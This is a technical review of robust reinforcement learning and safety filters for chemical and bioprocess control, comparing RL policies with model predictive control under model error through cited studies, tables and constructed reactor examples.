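Espinel‐Ríos, Walser and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Dynamic Metabolic Control*, trained policies on kinetic models of the bacterium *E. coli*. In the first model, the bacteria make fatty acids using an enzyme that becomes toxic above a certain level. Every hour for 25 hours, the policy sets the dose of an inducer that makes the cells produce the enzyme. Each episode drew random values for the starting conditions and two rate constants, one for making the enzyme and one for making the protein that represses it. The values came from normal distributions, with an uncertainty between 0% and 25%. The baseline was a constant dose that an earlier study had found best.

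| Uncertainty | Constant dose (g/L of fatty acid) | RL policy (g/L of fatty acid) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.61 | 2.27 |
| 10% | 1.57 ± 0.09 | 2.18 ± 0.20 |
| 15% | 1.54 ± 0.13 | 2.07 ± 0.31 |
| 20% | 1.46 ± 0.22 | 2.00 ± 0.39 |
| 25% | 1.38 ± 0.30 | 1.93 ± 0.45 |

Espinel‐Ríos and colleagues scored each policy on 500 simulated batches drawn from its training distribution, so the scores show that training worked but not that the policy would transfer to the real plant. They also didn't train a policy without randomization and test it under uncertainty, so the study can't show how much randomization helped. As uncertainty rose from 0% to 25%, yield fell 15% with the policy and 14% with the constant dose, which gives no sign that the policy was more robust.

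Every simulator used the same toxicity constants. The policy raised the enzyme quickly and then kept its average level below the toxic threshold of 1.0, though individual batches could still exceed it. In the model, an enzyme level 0.2 above the threshold cuts the rate of fatty acid production by 35%. If the real threshold were 0.8, a culture held just below 1.0 would lose almost that much, and no amount of variation in the two rate constants would have taught the policy to avoid the loss.

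The effect of randomization is clearer in a second model, of lactate production, where the policy used light to make an enzyme level follow a set profile. The policy switched the light abruptly midway through the batch without uncertainty, and more gradually with it. It produced 28% more lactate than constant full light with no uncertainty, but only 13% more with 15% uncertainty. The profile was fixed, so the policy couldn't choose a safer one.

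### Water tanks and simulated pH control

Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023), in *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*, tested a policy on a real laboratory plant with two tanks, one above the other. A pump fills the upper tank, which drains into the lower one, and the policy sets the pump voltage every two seconds to hold the lower tank at a chosen level. For the simulators, they drew the ratio of each tank's outlet area to its own area from 0.0015 to 0.0024, and the ratio of the pump constant to tank area from 0.07 to 0.17. With these ranges, the voltage that holds a given level differs between simulators by a factor of up to 3.9.

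The policy also received the accumulated tracking error, as a PI controller does. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on a single simulator, it ignored this input and learned which voltage suited each level. That was enough to track perfectly in that simulator, but not in one with other parameters. Training on the whole family forced the policy to use the accumulated error, because no single voltage for a given level works in all the simulators. This is direct evidence that randomization can stop a policy from relying on one model's exact parameters. However, the policy trained on the whole family oscillated somewhat with certain parameter values.

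Zhang and colleagues tested the policies on 500 simulators from the same family, then ran them on the real tanks without further training. The policies tracked the different setpoints correctly, although the real system had noisy sensors and tanks that could overflow, neither of which was in the simulator. Zhang and colleagues did not know the tanks' exact parameters, so it is unclear whether the plant lay inside the simulators' parameter ranges.

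They then opened a valve that let water escape from the upper tank. No simulator included this leak, but the policies still reached their setpoints. The simulators did include weaker pumps, and once the levels settle, losing part of the pumped water has the same effect on the lower tank as a weaker pump. If the real pump constant were 0.12, the middle of the training range, a leak of up to about 40% of the water would have the same effect as a pump still within that range.

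The trial did not include a policy trained on a single simulator, so the evidence that randomization helps comes only from the simulated comparison. Level control also offers little to exploit, because the reward is the negative squared error and cannot exceed zero in any simulator. Zhang and colleagues stress that conventional control would handle the tanks.

Their harder case, controlling the pH of wastewater by adding acid, was tested only in simulation. The 500 test plants were drawn from the same family as the training plants, which varied the acid feed and the wastewater flow relative to the tank volume. The family did not vary the ammonia concentration, which affects the water's buffer capacity (how strongly the water resists a change in pH). The paper names unknown, changing buffer capacity as a main difficulty of pH control, so the test left out one of the most likely differences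 from a real plant.

### A plant outside the training range

Mowbray, Zhang and Del Rio Chanona (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Scheduling of Chemical Production Processes*, moved the simulated plant outside the training range. Their policy assigns eight customer orders to four production units. In training, each batch time varied by one half-day period either way from its expected value, and the delivery dates were also random. The return is the negative of the sum of the total lateness and the time to finish all orders, both in half-day periods.

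They then ran the trained policy 500 times on each of several plants with wider variation in batch times. Each row of the table covers three settings of the delivery-date error, which had little effect.

| Variation in batch time on the plant | Average return | Average of the worst 20% | Estimated probability of meeting the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 period, as in training | −73.8 to −75.3 | −99.9 to −101.3 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
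| ±2 periods | −76.0 to −78.0 | −104.4 to −106.8 | 0.95 |
| ±3 periods | −81.5 to −83.9 | −116.2 to −121.7 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

The constraint forbids two units from working on the same order at once. The policy tolerated moderate departures from its training range, but beyond that, constraint satisfaction fell much faster than average return. For a batch with an expected time of four periods, 40% of the times on the ±2 plant and 57% on the ±3 plant were outside the training range.

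The plants with wider ranges of batch times were also slower on average, because no batch can take less than one period. On the ±3 plant, a batch with an expected time of two periods takes between one and five, or three on average. Some of the lost return therefore comes from longer batch times rather than unfamiliar conditions.

Mowbray and colleagues also trained policies to maximize the average of the worst 20% of returns. This raised that average in four of six settings compared with training on the overall average return. In the setting with every source of uncertainty, it rose from −101.1 to −96.7. The overall average also rose there, from −75.3 to −73.2, which could not happen if the original training had found the policy with the best overall average. Part of the gain is therefore probably noise in the search. They did not test these policies on the altered plants, so the study does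 not show whether training on the worst returns helps when the plant is outside the training range.

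## Does a predictive safety filter protect the plant when its own model is wrong?

Randomized training prepares a policy for a range of plants, but it does not check individual actions once the policy is running. A predictive safety filter sits between the policy and the plant and uses a model at every step to check whether a safe way of continuing exists after the proposed action. If none exists, it changes the action as little as possible. The filter works with policies from any training method because it needs only the plant's state and the proposed action. Its weak point is the model, which may contain the same error that the policy exploited in training.

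### The filter's optimization problem

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, set out the filter in a general form. Let x(k) be the measured state at step k, u_L the input that the policy proposes, and f the filter's model. The filter looks for N inputs that solve

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_L - u_0\|$$

subject to, for i = 0 to N−1,

$$x_0 = x(k),\quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in X,\quad u_i \in U,\quad x_N \in S$$

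X contains the states within the plant's limits, and U the inputs that the actuators can deliver. S is the terminal safe set, a region where a simple controller is known to keep the plant within its limits indefinitely, such as the neighbourhood of a stable steady state. The objective depends only on the first input, u₀. The other inputs form a backup plan that shows the plant can still reach S. If the policy's proposal can start such a plan, the minimum is zero and the proposal goes to the plant unchanged. Like MPC, the filter applies only u₀ and solves the problem again at the next step, but it minimizes the distance to the proposal instead of maximizing profit.

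### How one safe plan guarantees the next

Suppose the filter finds a plan at step k and the model is exact. Applying u₀ takes the plant to x₁, and the remaining inputs lead from there to S without crossing a limit. Therefore, a plan of N−1 steps exists at step k+1, whatever the policy proposes. The filter first tries to find a new full-length plan. If it can't, it solves the problem with N−1 steps at k+1, N−2 at k+2, and so on, trying for a full-length plan first each time. After at most N steps without a new full-length plan, the plant is in S and the simple controller takes over.

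The argument is simpler if S is control invariant, meaning that from every state in S some permitted input keeps the plant in S. The filter can then add one such input to the end of the old plan, so a full-length plan always exists. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) starts from this case.

Both versions assume that the plant arrives exactly at x₁. With a wrong model it arrives somewhere nearby, and the old plan may cross a limit from there. The 2018 filter allows for this by making the limits stricter the further ahead it plans. With the limits scaled to 1, the limit i steps ahead shrinks by

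$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}$$

Here ε is a design setting, and √ρ is roughly the fraction of a deviation from the plan that remains after one step of feedback. The limit on each planned state loosens slightly as that state moves one step closer to the present, which leaves room for the model's latest error.

The guarantee needs a bound on the model's error. For every ε there is an error size ê for which the filter keeps the plant within its limits at all times with a chosen probability, provided that the one-step model error stays below ê at every step with that same probability and the filter's first optimization problem has a solution. The theorem proves that ê exists but does not give its value. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest finding it by drawing plants from the model's parameter distribution, simulating the filter on them, and reducing ê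 until every run respects the tightened limits. These simulations would miss the effect of a side reaction that the model omits, because the sampled plants would omit it too.

In a simulated test of the filter, a pendulum had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185, and the initial data came only from around the hanging position. After eight episodes the pendulum reached the top with no violations, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the limits had shrunk by 38% by the last of the 20 planning steps, and a horizon of more than 57 steps would leave no permitted states. A slow plant that needs long plans would therefore need a smaller ε, which requires a more accurate model.

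### The heated reactor behind a filter

In the heated reactor, the plant temperature is 300 + 10u K and the limit is 350 K. Above u = 3, the model underestimates the temperature by 0.5(u − 3)² K. The policy proposes u = 5.25. Suppose the filter uses the training model to predict the temperature at which the reactor will settle, then compares it with the limit minus an assumed error bound.

| Assumed error bound | Highest input the filter allows | Plant temperature |
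|---|---|---|
| 0 K | 5.25 | 352.5 K |
| 1 K | 5.13 | 351.3 K |
| 2 K | 5.00 | 350.0 K |
| 3 K | 4.88 | 348.8 K |

The filter's protection depends on its error bound, and a bound estimated from the operators' data would be zero. Wabersich and Zeilinger also restrict the backup plans to conditions where the model's estimated uncertainty is small. That would stop the policy near u = 3 if the estimate rose sharply there, but an ensemble whose members share the false term would show no uncertainty.

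Frequent measurements can reduce the violation that model error causes. Suppose the reactor moves a fifth of the way to its settled temperature in each step, and the filter starts every prediction from the measured temperature. With no error bound, the filter allows u = 5.25 at 350 K, and the plant reaches 350.5 K. The filter then cuts u to 5.00 to bring the next predicted temperature back to 350 K. If the filter can keep running after a small violation, the reactor settles at about 350.4 K with u near 5.04. The violation shrinks from 2.5 K to 0.4 K because each prediction starts from a new measurement and so includes only one step of model error.

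### A reactor close to runaway

Measurements help much less when the plant amplifies deviations. In another constructed example, x is a reactor's temperature in kelvin above its operating point. In the filter's model the reaction multiplies x by 1.2 at each step, and the cooling system can change it by at most 1 K:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k,\qquad -1 \le u_k \le 1$$

The safety limit is x = 8, but full cooling can hold the temperature only up to x = 5. Above that, the reaction adds more heat than the cooling removes, so the filter has to keep x at or below 5.

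If the plant's factor is 1.25 instead of 1.2, full cooling can hold the temperature only up to x = 4. If the policy selects a higher heat input at x = 4, the filter limits it to u = 0.2, which gives x = 5 in the model but 5.2 on the plant. This 0.2 K error leaves the filter with no safe plan. Even with full cooling, the temperature rises to 5.5, 5.9, 6.3, 6.9 and 7.7, crossing the limit at the sixth step.

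An engineer can protect against errors of up to w per step by shrinking the safe region to (1−w)/0.2 and keeping the predicted temperature at least w below that region's edge. The table is for a policy that always applies as much heat as the filter allows.

| Assumed error per step | Edge of the filter's safe region | Result on the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 K | 5.0 K | Runaway |
| 0.1 K | 4.5 K | Runaway |
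| 0.2 K | 4.0 K | Settles at 4.0 K |
| 0.3 K | 3.5 K | Settles at about 3.4 K |

In the first reactor, a bound half as large as needed halved the violation, but here it only delays the runaway. This is more likely to matter with RL, because a policy trained for profit tends to run the plant along the edge of the region the filter allows.

### When the filter finds no plan

Disturbances or model error can push the plant into a state where the filter's optimization problem has no solution, so the filter cannot find a safe input. It then needs a fallback, but a crude one can cause chattering, rapid switching that wears out valves and heaters. Suppose the slow heated reactor has a fallback that cuts u to 4 whenever the measured temperature exceeds 350 K. The input then repeats a cycle of three steps at 5.25 and one at 4, and the temperature swings between about 348.3 K and 350.3 K. This earns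 a little over 1% less than a steady u = 5 and still breaks the limit once per cycle.

The usual alternative is to soften the limits in two stages. The first finds the smallest total violation any plan can achieve, and the second finds the input closest to the policy's proposal that doesn't exceed that violation. This always produces an input, but Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that it may never bring the plant back within its limits, because the total violation can stay the same when the old plan is shifted forward one step.

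Their 2021 method makes the limits stricter at each later step of the plan. As the plan moves forward, each predicted state has a looser limit than before, so the total violation falls. A penalty on the final state also reduces the violation for plans that don't reach the terminal set in time. They prove that the plant returns to the region where the original filter works if it starts within a certain distance of that region and no further disturbances occur.

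The proof covers a single upset but not a persistent model error, which acts as a new disturbance at every step. The two simulated examples, a small unstable system and a car, started outside the limits but otherwise followed the filter's equations. The method also cannot add cooling capacity, so in the runaway example a reactor at x = 5.2 is already beyond recovery, even in the model.

### Lost profit

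A filter can reduce profit even with a perfect model, because the safe input closest to the policy's proposal is not necessarily the most profitable safe input. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) addresses this by putting the filter in the training loop, so the policy learns how the filter will change its actions. It also uses the filter to start episodes from safe states, and reports that convergence improves significantly because the policy no longer explores unsafe states.

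Training the policy with the filter in place does not protect against an error that the filter shares with the simulator. In the heated reactor, the filter changes every proposal above 5.25 to 5.25, which earns the highest return and causes no violation in the simulator. The policy therefore learns to rely on the filter to enforce the limit, and in the real plant the filter acts too late. An engineer can penalize each correction, but Wabersich and Zeilinger note that the size of a correction can jump from one state to the next and is usually a poor measure of how dangerous the proposed input was.

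### Control barrier functions and invariant sets

A control barrier function replaces the backup plan with a condition on the current step. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside a safe region. For a plant whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that at every point of the region some permitted input satisfies

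$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\,(f(x)+g(x)u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The first term is the rate at which h changes. The condition lets h fall while the plant is well inside the region, requires it to fall more slowly near the edge, and stops it from falling at the edge. The filter applies the input closest to the policy's proposal that meets the condition.

Finding a barrier function that remains valid when the actuators have limits is harder than using one. In the runaway reactor, the obvious choice h = 8 − x fails because full cooling cannot stop the temperature from rising at x = 8. The function h = 5 − x is valid for the model, but the plant would need h = 4 − x. According to Wabersich and Zeilinger, computing such safe regions exactly is practical only for systems with up to three or four states. A predictive filter can start from a small terminal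 set and extend it by planning.

The condition includes the model terms f and g, so errors in them carry over directly to the condition. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a method by Brunke and Zhou that learns these terms from data while the system runs.

For chemical processes, Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, use the invariant set directly, written as a list of linear inequalities. They consider barrier functions hard to apply to process plants, which are large, nonlinear and tightly interconnected. During training in a model, the policy starts only from states in the set and receives a lower reward whenever the state leaves it. The program then restores the previous state so the policy can try again.

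When the policy runs on the plant, a "Safety Supervisor" predicts the next state for each proposed action. If that state lies outside the set, the policy trains further before the supervisor applies an action. On a simulated chemical reactor, using the set greatly reduced the data needed for training, and the closed loop remained stable with and without uncertainty. The proof for the uncertain case requires a set that stays invariant under every disturbance in a known range. That range plays the same role as the 0.2 K bound in the runaway example.

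Resetting the state could create a false reward if the engineer adds profit to the training objective. An action that takes the reactor out of the set might earn a large profit for one step, after which the simulator returns the reactor to safety at no cost. The penalty for leaving the set has to exceed any such profit.

Two other methods from process control build safety into training. *Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2023) designs the objective so that the learned value function is a barrier function. *Safe Transfer-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) keeps data collection and training inside an invariant set while a policy adapts from one process to another. In both, an error in the model that defines the safe region would weaken the protection.

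### Blending a learned policy with a model-based one

Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, combine two controllers instead of filtering one. Their method, RL-AR, applies a weighted average of an MPC action and a learned action:

$$a = \beta(s)\,a_{\mathrm{MPC}} + (1-\beta(s))\,a_{\mathrm{RL}}$$

The MPC controller uses an estimated model with the safety limits built in, while the learned policy is trained on data from the plant. MPC's weight β depends on the state s. It starts above 0.999, so MPC controls the plant almost alone at first, and falls in states where the learned policy is expected to earn a higher return.

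One of the test plants is a simulated stirred-tank reactor in which the controller has to raise a product's concentration from 0.5 to 0.6 mol/L. The plant differs from the estimated model in two parameters. The rate constant of the reaction that makes the product is 10% higher, and the activation energy of a side reaction is 5% higher. That 5% increase slows the side reaction by about two-thirds at the 130 °C feed temperature. The table gives the average number of failures in the first 100 training episodes on the plant, over five runs.

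| Method | Failed episodes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 |
| MPC with the estimated model | 0 |
| MPC plus a learned correction | 3.6 |
| SEditor, which learns to correct unsafe actions | 97.2 |
| Soft actor-critic, without safety measures | 99.2 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 100 |

The last three methods had no model in this comparison. Tian and colleagues also tried training them in the estimated model first, which reduced but did not eliminate failures on the reactor. After training, RL-AR controlled the reactor better than MPC and scored higher than soft actor-critic.

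This is a mild test of safety under model error. MPC never failed either, so its model was good enough to keep the reactor within limits. The target was far from those limits, since a run counted as a failure only if the product concentration left the range from 0.1 to 2 mol/L or another variable left a similarly wide range. Both parameter changes also favor the product, and Tian and colleagues did not test errors in the other direction.

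Tests on a simulated patient, whose blood glucose the controller regulates with insulin, used larger errors. RL-AR began to fail when two of the patient's parameters were both at or below about three-eighths of their estimated values. MPC's wrong model caused all of these failures. They ended once the learned policy, which had adapted to the patient, took over, but that is too late for a plant where a single failure is unacceptable.

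Tian and colleagues prove that β falls to zero if the learned policy becomes optimal, so the blend also loses MPC's protection by design. Their bound on how far the blend can depart from MPC applies to the return, not the safety limits, and it is infinite for a reactor with continuous temperatures because the number of states is one of its factors. A filter, by contrast, stays in place after training, but if its error bound is too large, it also keeps blocking safe, profitable actions.

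### Does a filter learned from the same data add protection?

A filter can catch some mistakes even if it shares the policy's training model. The policy may be poorly trained, have reached a state outside its training data, or have learned to allow small violations because the penalty was too low. In each case, the model still contains the information the filter needs to correct the action. But if the policy scores well because of an error in the model, the same error makes the filter classify the action as safe.

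The filter can even make matters worse. The wastewater model with the wrong sign predicts the next phosphate excess as 0.7 times the dose plus the 0.1 mg/L that arrives at every step. If a surge raised the excess to 2 mg/L, a policy might sensibly propose a dose of 2, which would lower the excess on the plant to 1.5 mg/L. A softened filter that used this model and limited the excess to 0.5 mg/L would cut the dose to 0.57, leaving the excess at 1.79 mg/L after the step.

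A filter learned directly, without the policy's model, has a different source of error but still depends on its data. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a barrier function on states that safety sensors have labelled safe or unsafe, and combines it with an ensemble of dynamics models. Its probability bounds hold for the real safe region only if the learned region lies entirely inside it and the episode starts in the learned region. The program can check the second condition by evaluating the barrier function at the starting state, but the first is harder to check because it requires knowing where the real region ends. A well-run plant also has few records of unsafe states, and if engineers generate the missing ones in the training simulator, the simulator's errors enter the filter.

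*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the explicit model and learns the parameters of the filter's optimization problem by RL. On benchmark tasks, the learned filter intervened less than the filters it was compared with and needed much less computation than conventional predictive filters. The filter's safety certificate does not yet cover system uncertainties, which the paper leaves to future work. A filter trained this way in the policy's own simulator would also be trained on the simulator's errors.

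Independent protection has to come from information the training model lacks, such as the wastewater plant's response to small random dose changes or a few cautious measurements between u = 3 and u = 5 in the heated reactor. A conventional high-temperature trip, which shuts the reactor down when a separate sensor crosses a threshold, needs no model while it runs, but choosing the threshold can require one. In the runaway reactor, the safety limit is x = 8, but a trip that only applies full cooling has to act before x = 4. An engineer who trusted the filter's model would set the trip at x = 5, which is too late.

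## Is reinforcement learning more vulnerable to model error than model predictive control?

Model predictive control (MPC) can exploit model errors just as RL training can, because it searches its model at every step for the plan with the best predicted outcome. Its advantage is that it can compare each prediction with the next measurement and correct for a steady error. A trained policy also reacts to measurements, but it keeps what it learned in the simulator until someone retrains it. Published comparisons seldom show whether model error harms RL or MPC more, because most of them give at least one side the correct model.

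### The same optimization at different times

*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann et al., 2025) describes MPC and RL as different ways of solving the same decision problem, with MPC solving it while the plant runs and RL solving it beforehand. If both had the same model, objective and horizon and optimized perfectly, they would choose the same action in every state.

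The heated reactor has a limit of 350 K, and when u is above 3, the model predicts temperatures that are too low. Suppose the heater can't go beyond u = 6. The table gives the temperature at which the plant settles, for a reactor that reaches its final temperature between moves and for one that gets only a fifth of the way there.

| Controller | Reactor settles between moves | Reactor moves a fifth of the way |
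|---|---|---|
| MPC without correction | 352.5 K | 350.4 K |
| Policy that is optimal in the model | 352.5 K | 350.4 K |
| MPC that corrects for its last prediction error | 350.0 K | 350.0 K |

The first two rows are identical because replanning with a wrong model repeats the same mistake. In the slower reactor, feedback helps both controllers equally. Only the correction in the last row makes their results differ.

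A real policy would probably do worse than the table suggests. In the simulator, a good policy rarely lets the temperature exceed 350 K, so its response to 350.4 K depends on how the network extrapolates from lower temperatures. MPC solves its optimization problem again at 350.4 K. It also produces a prediction that operators can compare with the plant's behavior, whereas a policy outputs only an action.

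Model errors are also quicker to fix with MPC. If engineers correct a rate constant in the MPC model, the controller uses the new value to compute its next action, whereas correcting the same constant in a simulator has no effect on the plant until they retrain the policy.

### Offset-free MPC

The usual way to add such a correction is offset-free MPC, which Son, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control*, set out for a linear model. It adds an artificial disturbance d to the model:

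$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + B_d d_k,\qquad d_{k+1} = d_k,\qquad y_k = Cx_k + C_d d_k$$

Here x is the state, u the input and y the measured outputs. The matrices A, B and C describe the process, and the engineer chooses B_d and C_d to set where the disturbance d acts. After each measurement, an estimator adjusts d in proportion to the gap between the measured and predicted outputs. The controller plans as if d will stay constant.

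The measurements can identify at most one disturbance per measured output. If the model has exactly one for each, the disturbance estimate d stops changing only when every predicted output matches its measurement. So if the plant settles, the model predicts its measured outputs correctly at that steady state, whatever caused the mismatch. This holds for a measured temperature at its limit, but not for an unmeasured impurity.

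Son and colleagues point out that the estimator needs time to find the right disturbance, and that the right value differs from one operating point to another, so performance can suffer when the setpoint changes. In the heated reactor that settles between moves, the first move still takes the plant to 352.5 K. The correction then overshoots to 349.3 K, the next move gives 350.2 K, and the swings die out around 350 K. Son and colleagues reduce the delay by recording the disturbance found at each past setpoint and fitting a neural network to the records. When the setpoint changes, the controller uses the network's value and the estimator corrects the remaining error. This improved control in their simulations, but it can't help on the first visit to a new region, where there are no records.

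A constant correction also cannot fix a model that puts the best operating point in the wrong place. In the earlier example where A turns into the product B and B slowly turns into waste, the model predicts a yield of 73% at 370 K, but the plant gives 31%. Subtracting the 42-point error gives these predictions:

| Temperature | Plant yield | Model yield | Model yield after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
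| 350 K | 45% | 45% | 3% |
| 356 K | 49% | 55% | 13% |
| 370 K | 31% | 73% | 31% |

The corrected model predicts the yield at 370 K exactly but still ranks that temperature first, so an MPC controller that maximizes yield would stay there. A persistent 42-point correction would at least alert the operators. Finding the better temperature requires an estimate of how yield changes with temperature, which takes either a better model or a deliberate temperature change on the plant.

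If the model has the wrong sign, the correction does harm. For example, the wastewater model predicts the next phosphate excess as 0.7 times the dose, although a higher dose actually lowers phosphate. An offset-free controller aiming for zero excess would set each new dose to the previous dose minus y/0.7, where y is the measured excess. As long as phosphate stayed above its setpoint, the controller would keep cutting the dose until the pump stopped.

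### Putting a PID controller inside the policy

A policy can have a similar correction. Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, build it into the policy's structure. Their neural network does not set the valve directly. It chooses the three settings of a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which extends the PI controller with a term for how fast the error is changing, and the PID controller computes the action:

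$$u_t = K_p e_t + \frac{K_p}{\tau_i}\sum_{j=0}^{t} e_j + K_p\tau_d\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

The error e is the setpoint minus the measurement. The sum of e over time keeps growing while any error remains, so the action keeps changing until the error is zero, provided the loop is stable, even if the plant needs more or less action than the simulator predicted. The network can adapt K_p, τ_i and τ_d to the operating point, which engineers otherwise do by tuning several controllers for different regions.

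On a simulated stirred-tank reactor, this policy tracked setpoints better than both an ordinary RL policy and a PID controller with fixed settings, most clearly for setpoint sequences outside the training range. It also coped better with disturbances that it could not observe in training.

In this design the policy cannot ignore the accumulated error, as Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren's water-tank policy did when they trained it on a single simulator. But the PID layer only brings the plant to a given setpoint. If another part of the system chose that setpoint using a wrong model, the policy will accurately reach the wrong setpoint. And if the simulator has the wrong sign for the effect of an action, training will give K_p the wrong sign, and the accumulated error will push the plant further from the setpoint.

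### Comparisons that give MPC the right answers

In the PC-Gym benchmarks, Bloor and colleagues compared their perfectly informed MPC controller with three RL algorithms: soft actor-critic (SAC); deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns a policy with no randomness; and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. The table gives the optimality gap, the difference between the MPC controller's median normalized return and the policy's.

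| Simulated process | DDPG | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred-tank reactor | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Extraction column | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.474 |
| Crystallizer | 0.304 | 0.246 | 0.211 |
| Four connected water tanks | 0.950 | 0.579 | 0.743 |

The policies trained on the same processes that served as the plant, so neither reinforcement learning nor model predictive control faced model error in these comparisons. The gaps measure how far each algorithm fell short after 50,000 training steps with default settings and a single random seed. The best algorithm differed between processes, so some of the gap probably reflects tuning.

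Another PC-Gym experiment comes closer to testing model error. SAC and DDPG learned to hold a reactor at 340 K while the temperature of its feed jumped to a random value between 330 K and 370 K for a third of the episode. Within that range, SAC's average gap was 77 and DDPG's was 139. When the feed jumped to 375 K, SAC's gap rose to 525 and DDPG's to 408. SAC's more aggressive control worked better in the training range but caused a large temperature spike outside it. The experiment shows how a policy degrades outside its training range, but it doesn't show how MPC would handle an unexpected jump, because MPC knew about the jump in advance.

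Bloor and colleagues also trained DDPG with and without a penalty for leaving the 321–327 K range. They report violation rates of 0.0003 with the penalty, 0.0727 without it, and zero for MPC. They define the rate as the share of episodes with a violation, but 50 test episodes could not produce a share as small as 0.0003. The rate may instead count time steps, since one violating step in 3,000 (50 episodes of 60 steps) would round to 0.0003. In that case, one of the 50 episodes broke a limit.

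Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues (2023) tried to make RL and MPC comparable in *Optimal Control of District Cooling Energy Plant with Reinforcement Learning and MPC*. Their simulated plant cools water for a group of buildings and can store it when electricity is cheap. The controller decides how many chillers run and sets four flow rates. RL and MPC both cut electricity costs by 16% to 18% compared with fixed rules and met the cooling demand about equally well. The RL policy switched chillers on and off more often, but it needed very little computation per step.

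The similar savings do not show that the methods are equally good. Guo and colleagues gave MPC error-free forecasts, which help in deciding when to store cold water, while the policy had only current conditions, including the electricity price and its recent average. But they also replaced the exact MPC problem, which was too hard to solve because chillers are either on or off, with an approximation that gives suboptimal plans. The study doesn't separate the effects of these two choices, and it did not vary the size of the model error.

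In *Benchmark study of reinforcement learning in controlling and optimizing batch processes*, Zhu, Castillo and colleagues (2022) similarly found that RL performed comparably to MPC on a simulated batch bioreactor and a simulated industrial polyol process, and needed less computation during operation.

### Comparisons with deliberate model error

Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, ran MPC with models that contained known errors. They tuned MPC, PPO and SAC with the same automated search and trained each RL algorithm with five random seeds. All the plants were simulated. The table gives the cost of each controller, so lower is better.

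| Plant and what the MPC model leaves out or gets wrong | MPC | PPO | SAC | Seeds where the better RL algorithm won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole: random noise in the cart's velocity | 101.4 | 131.6 | 103.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Cart with a pole: random noise in every state | 88.0 | 251.3 | 93.3 | 0 of 5 |
| Cart with a pole: friction and an uneven track | 104.2 | diverged | 96.3 | 5 of 5 |
| Stirred-tank reactor: wrong reaction rates | 1332.1 | 1345.5 | 1399.9 | 0 of 5 |
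| Drone: extra lift near the ground | 4.07 | 4.59 | diverged | 0 of 5 |

In the reactor, A turns into B and back, and the controller sets the heat input to make as much B as possible with little energy. The MPC model overestimated the rate constant of the forward reaction by 10% and underestimated that of the reverse reaction by 5%, so it overestimated the equilibrium ratio of B to A by 16%. PPO still did 1% worse than MPC on this objective, and SAC did 5% worse. Schulte and colleagues attribute this to the reactor's slowness. Material stays in the tank for 80 minutes on average and the controller acts every minute, so MPC has time to react.

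The policies seem to have trained on the plant itself, because SAC beat MPC on the uneven track in all five runs, and a policy trained without friction or slopes could not have learned about them. If so, the study compares MPC using a wrong model with RL trained on the plant. The reactor result is then stronger evidence for MPC, which won despite its wrong model, but the track result does not carry over to a policy trained in a simulator that lacks the friction.

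The MPC controllers assumed there were no disturbances and did not correct for them. An offset-free version might have narrowed the gap on the track, but probably would not have closed it. The friction reverses with the cart's direction and the slope changes with its position, so an estimate that assumes a constant disturbance would keep lagging behind.

### Predicting when better knowledge would help

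The study's main purpose was to test a way to decide, before training a policy, whether RL is worth trying. The first step is to simulate the MPC controller under many random disturbances and compare its cost, c, with the cost c* of a controller that knows those disturbances in advance. The average of 1 − c*/c is the knowledge advantage. For the reactor it was 0.003, so perfect knowledge of the disturbances would have reduced the cost by only 0.3% on average.

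If the advantage is large, the second part checks whether the model's errors depend on the state and the action, which would make them learnable, unlike random noise. With noise in every state of the cart, the knowledge advantage was 0.88 but the learnability score was zero, and RL did not beat MPC. With the uneven track, both scores were 0.98. The test agreed with the training results in all five cases and took about 9 minutes for the reactor, compared with two and a half hours to tune and train PPO.

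The test estimates the size of the disturbances from recorded data, so it can miss model errors in regions the data don't cover. The heated reactor's model fits the operators' records perfectly up to u = 3. The estimated disturbance would therefore be zero, as would the knowledge advantage, and the model would pass the test even though using it takes the plant to 352.5 K.

### What would make a comparison fair?

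The three main studies gave their controllers very different information.

| Experiment | Given to MPC | Given to the RL policy |
|---|---|---|
| PC-Gym's four processes | Exact equations, all future disturbances, a planning horizon chosen for each process | Training on the test process, default settings, one seed |
| District cooling | Error-free forecasts, an approximate optimization problem | Current conditions and the recent average price |
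| Reactor with wrong reaction rates | Wrong rate constants, automated tuning, no disturbance correction | Apparently training on the plant, automated tuning, five seeds |

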